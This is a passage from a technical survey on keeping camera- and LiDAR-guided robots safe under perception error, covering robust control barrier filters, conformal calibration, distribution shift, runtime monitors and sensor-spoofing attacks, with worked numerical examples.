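A single bound for all conditions can be too wide in some and too narrow in others. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies vehicles that navigate tunnels with laser range maps, which smoke and fog degrade. A margin calibrated on all the data together rules out passages that are wide enough in clear air, and it covers too few of the errors in fog. Kim and Kim estimate visibility in each direction from the share of laser pulses that return, and use it to choose among separately calibrated margins. They also remove a second clearance buffer that planners usually add to the calibrated one. In simulated flights through a foggy tunnel, the vehicle entered the forbidden zone in markedly fewer flights and reached more goals, though apparently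 not many more.

Over-approximation in the mathematics also reduces performance. For example, the Lipschitz constants in the MR-CBF condition cut the speed limit of the robot heading for the post from 3.5 to 2.3 m/s, even though the perception system is the same.

The last source of lost performance is a conflict between possible states. If a robot can't tell which side of a pillar's centre it is on, stopping may be the only action that suits both cases. A more precise calculation only confirms the conflict. A robot that is still far away could commit to one side and take a slightly longer route. A safety filter doesn't do this by itself, because it changes the proposed action as little as possible, and the proposed action is to drive straight ahead.

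### A safe action that the filter cannot find

Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The state x is a single number, and

ẋ = x(x² − 1.1025) + (1 − x²)u

The safe set is h(x) = 1 − x² ≥ 0, and α(h) = h. The CBF condition becomes

s(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0, with s(x) = 1 + 1.205x² − 2x⁴ and b(x) = 2x³ − 2x

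Here s stands for everything that doesn't depend on the action, and b is the effect of each unit of action. The estimate is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

| True state x | s(x) | b(x) | Total with u = 0 | Total with u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.459 | −0.185 | 0.459 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 1.05 | −0.103 | 0.215 | −0.103 | 0.328 |

With u = 2, the total rises steadily from 0.95 to 1.05, so the condition also holds in between. Any u from about 0.48 to 2.47 works.

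The MR-CBF condition finds none of these actions. At the estimate, b is zero, so no action can raise the left-hand side above 0.205. With the Lipschitz constants for this interval, the required margin is

0.05 × (4.63 + 2.10 + 4.62|u|) ≈ 0.34 + 0.23|u|

This exceeds 0.205 even at u = 0, and acting only makes it larger. The condition would require |u| to be negative.

A standard technique from robust optimisation, which uses the exact range of each coefficient instead of a Lipschitz constant, also fails. It allows s to be anywhere between −0.103 and 0.459 and b anywhere between −0.185 and 0.215, so b could be negative when u is positive, or positive when u is negative. In the worst case the action never helps, and s = −0.103 leaves the total below zero. But that worst case combines the s of one state with the b of another. The reachability calculation had the same error when it used simple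 intervals.

The example is slightly artificial, because every state above 1 is outside the safe set. If the system has been safe so far, its state must be between 0.95 and 1, where doing nothing satisfies the condition, but none of these methods uses that knowledge.

### Robust CBFs and the enlarged set

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* avoids infeasibility by choosing a margin that disappears when the action has no effect. The robust control barrier function (R-CBF) condition is typically

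a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖b(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖b(x̂)‖²

The designer picks the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂, and ε doesn't appear. If the action has no limits, every CBF is also an R-CBF, so a solution always exists.

The proof treats an error in the estimate as an error in the action. The controller applies k(x̂) when it would have applied k(x) had it known the true state. If the two never differ by more than γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If they can differ by a larger amount D, the theorem protects only the enlarged set

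α(h(x)) ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂)

In the running example, ‖b‖ is 1 everywhere, so the condition subtracts γ₁ + γ₂ from the speed limit. If the sum is 0.5 m/s, the rule is v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 3), the same as the MR-CBF rule for ε = 1 m. If the sum is 0.25 m/s, the rule is v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2.5). The vehicle then keeps its 2 m distance for errors up to 0.5 m, but with an error of 1 m it can get as close as 1.5 m. That may be acceptable if the 2 m limit was a comfort margin, but not if it marks a physical boundary such as the edge of a platform.

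Tan's example shows how the R-CBF always finds a solution. At the estimate, b is zero and the margin vanishes, so the condition becomes 0.205 ≥ 0 and permits every action. If the ordinary controller proposes u = 5, the filter accepts it, but the true condition at 0.95 then fails by 0.47.

Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ give more protection up to a point. In one simulation, a robot had to stay within 1 unit of a corridor's centre line while following a path that went outside that range. With both values at 2 and an error of 0.1, it stayed near the centre and barely followed the path. Very large values also make the controller react sharply to tiny changes in the estimate. The same error then causes a larger difference between actions, which reduces the tolerable error.

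### Adjusting the margin during the run

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) recompute γ₁ and γ₂ at every control step. Their program samples states within the current error bound, computes the filter's action in each, and sets D to the largest difference from the action at the estimated state. It then searches a grid for the γ₁ and γ₂ that minimise the enlargement of the safe set. With no estimation error, both fall to their minimum and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one.

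The test used a tracked robot that had to weave between two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. A camera and an inertial sensor supplied the position, and the error bound was the 95% interval computed by the position estimator. The grid search took about 13 ms, which fits within a 20 ms control cycle.

With fixed values, the robot was safe but braked early, and its "deviation period", which measures how long it strayed from the reference path, was 35.8 s. With adaptive values, it was also safe, and the deviation period fell to 16.6 s. Without any margin, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over. A fourth version, which reduced the margin far from the boundary but ignored the current size of the error, was safe in simulation but violated the constraint on the real robot.

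Adaptation weakens the argument. The largest difference among sampled states may be smaller than the largest difference among all states, and the 95% interval is correct only if the position estimator's uncertainty estimates are correct. So the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will stay within the stated set, even though it stayed within the original one.

An ordinary CBF filter also got stuck at the first obstacle, and in simulation this happened even with a perfect estimate. Its barrier function accounted for forward speed but not steering, so the filter could brake but not steer around the obstacle. The error bound is therefore not always the reason a robot gets stuck.

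### Checking all possible states together

The duality method of Tan and colleagues keeps the original safe set and targets the over-approximation directly. It plots each state in the state-estimate set as a point with coordinates b and s. These points form a curve or a cloud, and an action u is acceptable if b·u + s ≥ 0 at all of them. If the inequality holds at two points, it holds at every weighted average of them. The method can therefore replace the points with their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them, without losing any acceptable action.

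Suppose the hull is a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, described by linear inequalities Wη ≤ m, where η stands for the pair (b, s). For a given u, finding the worst point is a linear program. By linear programming duality, the worst value is non-negative exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

Wᵀλ = −(u, 1) and mᵀλ ≤ 0

These conditions are linear in u and λ together, so the filter can search for both at once and still be a quadratic program. In the example, it would find the actions between 0.48 and 2.47, except any lost by approximating the curve with a polygon.

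If the action has no limits, some action is safe for every possible state as long as the hull contains no point with b = 0 and s ≤ 0. This condition can fail, for example, when a robot drives towards a pillar at a fixed speed and can only steer. Steering left helps in one possible state and harms in the other, so some weighted average of the two has b = 0. If the robot is close enough for s to be negative in both states, no steering angle is safe for both.

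In a simulated system with two state variables, the MR-CBF condition had no solution once the error exceeded 0.1 in each variable, whereas the duality method kept the system safe at every error tested. The duality method needs a polygon or ellipsoid that encloses the hull, because the hull itself rarely has exactly either shape. For the two-variable system, Tan and colleagues computed a polygon guaranteed to enclose the hull. For a Segway, they fitted an ellipsoid around 1,000 sampled states, but this doesn't prove that the ellipsoid also encloses the states between the samples. They also don't show that a machine with a permitted action now will still have one later.

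### Letting the estimate decide which way to turn

Rober and colleagues proposed two filters in August 2026 that give up part of the check in order to avoid the conflict. The drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF) takes the worst value of s over all possible states but evaluates b only at the estimate:

min s(x) + b(x̂)·u ≥ 0

If the estimate places the robot to the left of the pillar, the filter directs it around the left side without delay. The condition can fail to protect the robot only if the action works less well in the true state than in the estimated one.

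A test after each step can rule this out. It subtracts the largest possible shortfall in the action's effect and checks that the result is still non-negative. This requires the worst s plus the worst b·u to be non-negative. Treating the coefficients separately in this way yielded no action in Tan's example. The DMR-CBF condition has no solution there either, because b is zero at the estimate and the worst s is −0.103. The certificate is therefore likely to be missing in the situations the filter was designed for, where different possible states require opposite actions. Rober and colleagues don't report how often it held in their tests.

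The neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF) replaces the minimisation with a small network that computes a margin from the estimate and the error bound. The network first learns to imitate the DMR-CBF. It then trains on simulated runs, with penalties for violations, for departures from the proposed action and for large margins. This lets the margin shrink wherever the runs stay safe without it. The NMR-CBF has no formal guarantee, and its margin can be too small, particularly in situations unlike its training.

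### The quadrotor and the robot dog

Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to reach a goal by flying past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. They ran 1,000 flights for each filter at each error level. The table shows the results at levels 0.10 and 0.30. A timeout means the quadrotor stayed safe but did not reach the goal in time. The R-CBF rows give the fixed value used for both γ₁ and γ₂.

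| Filter | Collisions at 0.10 / 0.30 | Timeouts at 0.10 / 0.30 | Time to goal at 0.10 / 0.30 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 0.1% / 17.7% | 0% / 0% | 4.50 s / 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, 0.2 | 0% / 15.5% | 0% / 0% | 4.50 s / 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, 1.0 | 0% / 3.8% | 0% / 0% | 4.54 s / 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive R-CBF | 0% / 15.7% | 0% / 0% | 4.50 s / 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
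| Duality | 0% / 0% | 3.0% / 2.0% | 4.59 s / 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.53 s / 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.50 s / 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

At the lower error level, the choice of filter hardly matters for safety. At the higher one, three filters avoided every collision, and their flight times differed by at most 0.12 s. The duality method's main drawbacks are timeouts and computing time. It takes 45 ms per step on a desktop computer, so it can run only about 22 times a second. Its timeouts are consistent with Rober and colleagues' explanation that requiring a single action to be safe for all possible positions makes it hard to choose a side.

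The adaptive R-CBF had surprisingly many collisions, about as many as the weaker fixed version. It also took 0.54 ms per step, far less than the 13 ms that Daş and colleagues needed on their robot. The computers differ, but the implementations may differ too, so the result may not reflect how well the original method performs.

Zero collisions in 1,000 flights are still consistent with a true collision rate of about 0.3%. The more serious limitation is that the error was a constant offset during each flight, whereas a bound of ε also permits errors that change over time. The test shows that the NMR-CBF handles constant offsets well, but it had trained on offsets of the same kind.

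In the hardware trials, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, had to walk past two obstacles while relying on its own odometry. In earlier runs the robot had underestimated the distance it walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with the ordinary CBF and in none with the NMR-CBF. If the two filters were equally safe, a result at least this favourable to the NMR-CBF would still occur about one time in ten. The researchers set the error bound to cover both errors, which they already knew. The trials therefore support the NMR-CBF when the bound is correct, but they don't test whether engineers could have found that bound.

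### Narrowing the bound until the machine works

Engineers under pressure to deliver a working robot have a reason to reduce ε until the robot moves, regardless of the error data. A robot that stands still fails visibly on the first day of testing, while a bound that is slightly too small may cause no trouble for months.

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, write that in practice engineers get good performance from robust filters by "conceding theoretical safety guarantees and tuning controller robustness parameters". Their robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles. They used an MR-CBF margin of the form a + b‖u‖, with a and b constant, and estimated Lipschitz constants gave a = 0.065 and b = 0.485. With these values the simulated robot was safe but made no progress towards its goal.

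They then had a person watch runs with different settings, pick the ones they preferred, and label the unsafe ones. After 30 rounds in simulation, the preferred values were a = 0.5 and b = 0.015. The tuning had raised the constant part of the margin and nearly removed the part that grows with the action. The search never allowed b above 0.05, about a tenth of the derived value. Seven more rounds indoors, until the user was satisfied, reduced b to zero. The safety theorem requires both constants to be at least as large as the derived ones, so as stated it doesn't apply to the tuned controller. The robot did walk between the obstacles, indoors and on grass, and Cosner and colleagues say that they relaxed the requirements.

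Conformal bounds make the same move easy, because the confidence level is an explicit setting. Kim and Kim list published planners that, when the calibrated region blocks every route, fall back to the highest confidence level that leaves a path open, or turn the constraint into a penalty. The region the robot avoids is then no longer the calibrated one. Suppose that in 99 calibration runs the 95th smallest error is 0.5 m and the 80th is 0.4 m. The 1.2 m robot can pass through the 2 m gap if its engineers accept an 80% guarantee. That may be reasonable for a warehouse robot with soft bumpers, but documentation that still lists a 95% guarantee would be misleading.

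Reducing ε inside an MR-CBF is worse, because *Safety Under State Uncertainty* notes that the framework gives no inherent guarantee if engineers design for less than the true error. An R-CBF at least protects an enlarged set, and engineers can calculate how much larger it is. A practical safeguard would be to fix ε from the error data before anyone tests whether the machine can do its job with that ε. If it can't, the options are a better sensor, a wider gap or a lower speed. If the team still chooses a smaller ε, the safety claim should state the new failure probability.

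### When the safe action is to stop

All these trade-offs look easier if the machine can always stop. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* gives a useful test of whether it can, because its guarantee requires a set of safe states in which the backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely. A slow robot in an empty room meets this requirement by standing still.

On a motorway, stopping in the lane counts as a safe backup only if the safe set ignores the traffic behind. A car stopped in a live lane satisfies the theorem of Mitsch and colleagues even if another vehicle hits it from behind. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder would be a better backup, but the car needs to perceive the lanes and the neighbouring traffic to get there, and it may be using the backup because its perception is poor.

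A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair. The closest it can come is circling at a safe height, which it can do only until fuel runs low and only if its position estimate is good enough to keep it clear of terrain. A quadrotor can hover, but it drifts if its position estimate drifts, and its battery lasts minutes.

Rober and colleagues count a timeout as safe in their quadrotor results, so at the higher error level the duality method, with 2% timeouts, looks better than the stronger fixed R-CBF, with 3.8% collisions. That ranking is reasonable for a quadrotor with spare battery, but some of the timeouts should be counted as collisions if the vehicle can't wait safely.

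## When operation differs from the calibration data

An error bound, wide or narrow, describes the conditions in which engineers measured it. Three things can change afterwards:

- The environment. In fog, or with a scratched lens, the same network makes larger errors in the same states.
- The perception software. After retraining, the recorded errors belong to a network that is no longer in the vehicle.
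- The states the vehicle visits. A new controller may take it to places that no calibration run reached.

A software update is the easiest of these changes to handle if the engineers kept the calibration images and their labels. They can run the new network on the old images and compute a new bound without driving the vehicle again. But the old images show only where the vehicle went under the old network, and the new network's errors may take it elsewhere.

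Engineers can't prevent fog. The change in visited states, however, is one they cause themselves when they build a safety filter from the bound.

### A filter that invalidates its own calibration

Suppose the camera in the running example overestimates short distances, perhaps because the bottom of the obstacle drops out of the picture. Its estimate is exact at distances d of 5 m or more and too high by 0.4(5 − d) m at shorter distances. The error at a given distance is the same in every run.

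For the calibration runs, the engineers choose a cautious margin of 2 m. The vehicle drives at a speed of 0.5(d̂ − 4) and stops when the reading d̂ falls to 4 m. The true distance is then 3.33 m, so the error is 0.67 m, the largest of the run. Every run has the same largest error, so conformal prediction returns a bound of 0.67 m no matter how many runs they record.

The engineers put 0.67 m into the filter, which now allows 0.5(d̂ − 2.67). The vehicle drives past 3.33 m, the error keeps growing, and the vehicle stops 1.11 m from the obstacle. It breaks the 2 m limit in every run, even though the arithmetic is correct. The guarantee assumed that the calibration runs were exchangeable with a run under the new filter, but the engineers collected the data before that filter existed.

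The harm from a mismatch depends on where the camera's errors are largest. If they are largest at long range, the largest error of each run occurs at the start, whatever the filter does later, so one calibration is enough.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a similar failure for errors in a motion model. Their system is safe in every run under a fixed controller. They use those runs to compute a conformal margin and build a CBF filter with it, but the filtered system leaves the safe set in every run. The example is extreme because the model has the effect of the action backwards, and a larger margin therefore makes the filter push harder towards danger. But the argument has the same gap, and people who build such filters know about it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using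 Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its filter may switch between controllers differently in service than during calibration.

### Does recalibration settle?

The obvious remedy is to calibrate again under the new filter. The table shows what happens if the engineers keep doing so.

| Round | Margin in the filter | Closest distance | Largest error in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
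| 1 | 2.00 m | 3.33 m | 0.67 m |
| 2 | 0.67 m | 1.11 m | 1.56 m |
| 3 | 1.56 m | 2.59 m | 0.96 m |
| 4 | 0.96 m | 1.60 m | 1.36 m |
| 5 | 1.36 m | 2.26 m | 1.09 m |

When a filter lets the vehicle get too close, the errors are large, so the next filter has a wider margin. That filter stops the vehicle early, where the errors are small, so the margin shrinks again. The margins settle at 1.2 m, which makes the vehicle stop exactly 2 m away, but until then every second filter is unsafe.

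The margins may not settle at all. If the error grew by 0.6 m per metre instead of 0.4 m, the margins after the first would be 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 2.81 and 0.28 m, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle with the 0.28 m margin.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a correction for the change of filter. Let r be the margin in use, q the bound calibrated from its runs, and κ a limit on how much a run's score can change per unit of change in the margin. The next margin r′ has to satisfy

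r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In the running example, κ is 2/3 and the first-round values give r′ = 1.2 m straight away. The correction is exact here because the error changes by exactly κ for each metre of margin. Usually κ is only an upper limit on this change, and the margin shrinks more slowly.

With this correction, every filter produced by an update has the chosen coverage with high confidence. By contrast, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier iterative method that is proven to converge but has no guarantee after each update.

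The method requires knowing κ, which combines two smoothness constants. The first measures how strongly the margin affects the controller, and the second measures how strongly the controller affects the errors. The formula for the second grows exponentially with run length. The first margin must already be safe, each round needs new runs, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. In Jahanshahi and Chen's obstacle-avoidance example, κ is zero because the filter doesn't affect the estimation error.

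The correction was tested in two simulations, neither of which involved a camera. In the 2025 paper, a car had to avoid a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the bound covered errors in predicting the pedestrian's path. With plain recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, while the corrected margins met the 90% target. In the 2026 paper, a robot with an inaccurate motion model crossed a maze of 17 obstacles. Coverage was 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with plain recalibration and 99.8% with the correction. The robot stayed safe in every run, even with the two methods that fell short of the 90% target, and the correction was more cautious than that target required.

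Engineers can also avoid the circularity by measuring the error at every distance from 10 m down to 2 m before they build any filter. The largest error is 1.2 m, and a filter with that margin always keeps the vehicle within the measured range. Yang and colleagues calibrate over a grid of states in this way, but a grid is practical only for a few state variables.

### What the statistical repairs cost

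Some methods keep the old calibration data and account for the difference statistically, which requires a measure of how different two distributions are. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

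**Accepting a loss of coverage.** Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that the coverage is at least

1 − δ − (Σ wᵢ TVᵢ)/(1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that engineers fix in advance for calibration run i. TVᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the whole data set and its distribution after swapping run i with the new run. For independent runs, TVᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two runs.

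If conditions drift gradually, engineers can give older runs less weight, for example by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. But this reduces the effective sample size. A finite 95% bound needs weights that add up to at least 19, and with a factor of 0.9 they never add up to more than 9, no matter how many runs there are.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all the calibration runs come from one distribution and the new run comes from another, coverage falls by at most the distance between the two. If fog rises from 4% to 24% of runs and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.2, so a 95% guarantee drops to 75%. In the earlier example, where the bound fails in every foggy run and 1% of clear ones, actual coverage drops from 95.04% to 75.24%, so the formula is only slightly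 pessimistic. Nobody knows next winter's distance in advance, and Zhou and colleagues list theirs as an assumption, not an estimate. For the camera that errs at close range, the distance between the scores before and after the change of filter is 1, so the guarantee drops to zero.

**Reweighting.** If engineers know how the conditions have changed, they can give each calibration run the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

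where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of its conditions before and after the change. The bound becomes a weighted quantile of the old scores. In the fog example, each foggy run gets a weight of 6 and each clear run 0.79. This restores the full 95%, provided that errors within fog and within clear weather keep their old distributions. The unequal weights make the 475 runs about as informative as 233 equally weighted ones.

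The ratio is undefined for states that no calibration run visited, so reweighting can't fix the circular example. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the idea to systems whose choices influence the data they later receive. Their theorem covers any joint distribution that has a density, but applying it requires knowing the density and summing over every ordering of the data. With 19 calibration runs and one new run, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. They derive faster versions for cases where the system itself causes the shift, so the shift's probabilities are known.

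**A stricter quantile in each region.** Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, divide the inputs into regions and assume that the distribution of errors changes smoothly within each one. If moving by one unit changes it by a total variation distance of at most L, and the region has diameter Δ, the method uses the quantile at level

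1 − δ + LΔ

instead of 1 − δ. The coverage within the region is then at least 1 − δ, however the new controller distributes its visits there. The method requires LΔ < δ, which can force the regions to be tiny. Suppose the close-range camera also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. L is then about 0.8 per metre, so for δ = 5% each region has to be narrower than 6 cm. With regions half that size, the quantile is at 97.5% and needs at least 39 samples per region, or 3,744 samples for the distances between 2 and 5 m. Without the noise, no finite L exists, because errors of exactly 1.20 m and exactly 1.19 m have a total variation distance of 1.

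Wang and colleagues developed the method to predict pedestrians' movements, and they assume that the vehicle observes its own state perfectly. A vehicle that relies on a camera would have to determine its region from the same state estimate whose error is in question. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so extending it to a whole run requires a further correction.

**Limiting the change of controller.** In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) leave the bound alone and restrict the new controller. They assume that both controllers choose actions at random with known probabilities, π_safe for a controller that is already known to be safe enough and π_new for the one engineers would like to use. The deployed controller picks action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

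min(π_new(a|x), β π_safe(a|x))

If the safe controller accelerates 10% of the time and the new one 80%, a cap of β = 2 leads to acceleration 50% of the time. The method estimates the risk at each β by reweighting the safe controller's recorded losses. It starts from the smallest β and stops before the estimate exceeds the target. The expected loss is then at most the target plus a term for how much the chosen β depends on any single calibration sample.

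This method is poorly suited to a safety filter. A filter always picks the same action in the same situation, so wherever the old and new filters disagree, the ratio of their probabilities is infinite. The guarantee also averages over situations and requires their distribution to stay the same, but a vehicle's actions determine which situations come next. Treating a whole run as one action would solve the problem of the changing distribution, but the ratios would then multiply across steps, and a ratio of 1.1 at each step becomes about 13,800 over 100 steps. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as designing molecular sequences, where each proposal can count as a separate decision.

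**Adapting during operation.** Online methods adjust the bound after each miss. Let δ_t be the miss level at step t, and let m_t be 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't. The rule is

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + η(δ − m_t)

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up T steps gives an average miss rate of

δ + (δ₁ − δ_{T+1})/(ηT)

Once δ_t falls below zero, the bound is infinite, so the next step cannot be a miss and δ_t never falls far below zero. It also cannot rise far above one, so the last term vanishes over time. This holds without any assumption about the data.

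It does need m_t, which can't be computed without the true state. In motion prediction, the true position can be observed a moment later, but a vehicle that relies on its camera for distance has no access to the true distance unless another sensor measures it.

Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this rule in a simulated cruise control with access to the true state. A fixed margin kept 162 of 180 test episodes safe and the online rule kept 157 safe, a difference that could be due to chance. When they prevented the margin from shrinking below its initial value, coverage rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, but safety did not change.

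### Why a good average does not keep the vehicle safe

If one bad estimate causes the vehicle to leave the safe set, the invariance proof no longer applies, even if all later estimates are accurate.

Suppose the vehicle uses a margin of 0.5 m and has stopped 2.5 m from the obstacle. The camera, which delivers ten estimates a second, starts to overestimate the distance by 4 m. The vehicle crosses the 2 m line after 3 bad estimates and reaches the obstacle after 20. If these are the only misses in a run of 1,000 estimates, the miss rate is 2%, well below a target of 5%.

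The online rule reacts too late here, even if it learns of each miss at once. With η = 0.01 and δ_t at 5%, it takes six misses for the bound to become infinite and the vehicle to stop. If the errors in the calibration data never went much above 0.5 m, the vehicle is by then about 1.4 m from the obstacle. A run of steps without a miss beforehand makes the problem worse, because each one raises δ_t and narrows the bound. Wang and colleagues likewise object to online recalibration for pedestrians because it corrects the bound only after the errors have happened.

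### What a monitor can detect without the true state

A monitor could switch to a fallback controller when the bound fails, but it can't observe the true state either, so it has to detect the failure from indirect signs.

A second sensor provides a check on the assumed error bounds during operation. If the camera is accurate to 1 m and a radar to 0.3 m, their readings can differ by at most 1.3 m. A larger difference proves that at least one bound has failed, but not which one. The test is certain to catch a camera error only above 1.6 m, because the radar may err by 0.3 m in the same direction. If a wrong map or heavy rain causes the same error in both sensors, their readings agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

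The camera's readings can also be checked against the vehicle's own motion. Two errors within ε can change the apparent movement by at most 2ε, so a larger discrepancy indicates a failure. For the camera that errs at close range, with the faulty margin of 0.67 m and exact wheel sensors, the readings between 5 m and a distance d fall short of the real movement by 0.4(5 − d). This shortfall exceeds 1.33 m only when the vehicle is closer than 1.67 m, so the alarm comes after the vehicle has crossed the line. This check catches sudden jumps more easily than an error that grows smoothly.

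A monitor that compares new images with the calibration images could have given an earlier warning in this case. No calibration run went closer than 3.33 m, so the monitor could react there, more than a metre before the line. It would also react in every run, because runs with the new filter always go closer than runs with the old one. Unfamiliarity is also only loosely related to error. A network may judge distance correctly the first time it processes images of snow, but misjudge it in an ordinary street.

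The 2026 paper by Prinster and colleagues recommends detecting shifts with conformal martingales, which make such comparisons statistically precise. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against exchangeability. It ranks each new run's unfamiliarity score among the earlier scores, expresses the rank as a fraction u between 0 and 1, and multiplies the capital by, say, 2u. If nothing has changed, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If every new run is stranger than all the calibration runs, the capital passes 100 after seven runs. This helps a fleet operator but doesn't protect a vehicle on its first foggy drive. Betting on single images would be faster, but consecutive images are not exchangeable.

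### Acting on the most dangerous state the reading allows

Miao and colleagues don't wait for an alarm. They correct every reading before it reaches the controller, by using a perception contract backwards. The contract M gives the permitted readings for each true state, and its preimage gives the states in which a reading y is permitted:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the perception system conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. The method picks the highest-risk state that is in both this set and the invariant set R, and passes it to a controller designed for perfect perception.

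In the running example, the contract d̂ ≤ d + 1 has the preimage d ≥ d̂ − 1. The riskiest state is the closest one, at d̂ − 1 or 2 m, whichever is larger. Applying the original rule 0.5(d − 2) to that distance gives a speed of 0.5(d̂ − 3), or zero for readings below 3 m, which is the rule the vehicle already had.

The safety theorem requires conformance and a measure of risk under which any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car in front. It can fail for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge need opposite corrections, and no ranking of the two states makes one action safe for both.

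Miao and colleagues learned the preimage from data instead of deriving it from a contract. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries with the same reading return a spread of possible states. They tested the method on a cruise control with lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios, all safe with perfect perception. With the real perception networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe.

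The recovered runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. The uncorrected runs can't be compared on time because they ended in a collision or outside the lane. In clear weather, where the car was safe without correction, the average delay was still 2.6%.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance. Each controller ran 15 bad-weather scenarios with the same roads, weather and networks. The first failed in nine, the second in three and the third in none. The training data came from runs of a single safe controller. The first controller may have driven into states that those runs did not cover, or it may be less tolerant of errors, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Miao and colleagues found the nonconforming states in the simulator's logs, which record the true state, but a car on a real road has no such record.

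## Attacks that push perception error past the bound

An attacker increases perception errors deliberately, unlike fog or a new controller, and error statistics from ordinary driving don't predict the errors an attack causes.

In the running example, the perception error is assumed to be at most 1 m, and the vehicle drives at 0.5(d̂ − 3) m/s. Suppose an attacker makes the camera overestimate the distance by 3 m. Then d̂ is d + 3, the speed is 0.5d, and the vehicle comes to rest at a true distance of 0 m. If it starts 10 m away, it crosses the 2 m line after 3.2 s, still moving at 1 m/s. The proof remains valid, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only errors of up to 1 m.

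### Why calibration data gives no protection

Suppose the network misjudges the distance by more than 1 m on one image in a million. Engineers may never see such an image in testing, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then show it to the camera on every approach. The error then exceeds 1 m 100% of the time, although the network hasn't changed. The attacker can also produce images that would never occur in ordinary driving.

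The rank argument behind conformal prediction also fails, because an attacker can make the new run rank last every time, however many calibration runs there are. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) cites earlier work showing that ordinary conformal prediction misses its target coverage on attacked data.

A worst-case bound is more robust, but only for the images it covers. A bound proved from a sensor model of a clean road sign doesn't apply once somebody puts a sticker on the sign. To prove anything about attacks, engineers have to replace the assumption about frequencies with an attacker model, which states what the attacker can change.

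### Size, direction and duration

For a safety proof, the technique behind an attack matters less than its effect on the error.

Some attacks produce errors far larger than any plausible ε. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes attacks on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In tests on a real ground robot, false or missing laser returns shifted the estimated position by several metres. Adding false returns worked better in simulation, but removing true ones worked better on the real robot. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) attacked camera-based perception in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They projected light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from a network's depth estimates.

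The direction of the error determines who is in danger. Removing an obstacle from the sensor data acts like an overestimate of distance, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle. A phantom obstacle acts like an underestimate, which can cause a rear-end collision, as in the braking study by Ghosh and colleagues. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can both hide obstacles and create phantoms in LiDAR data, and warns that a phantom may trigger emergency braking. Comparing LiDAR with a camera doesn't establish whether an object is a phantom, because the camera could have missed a real object in poor light.

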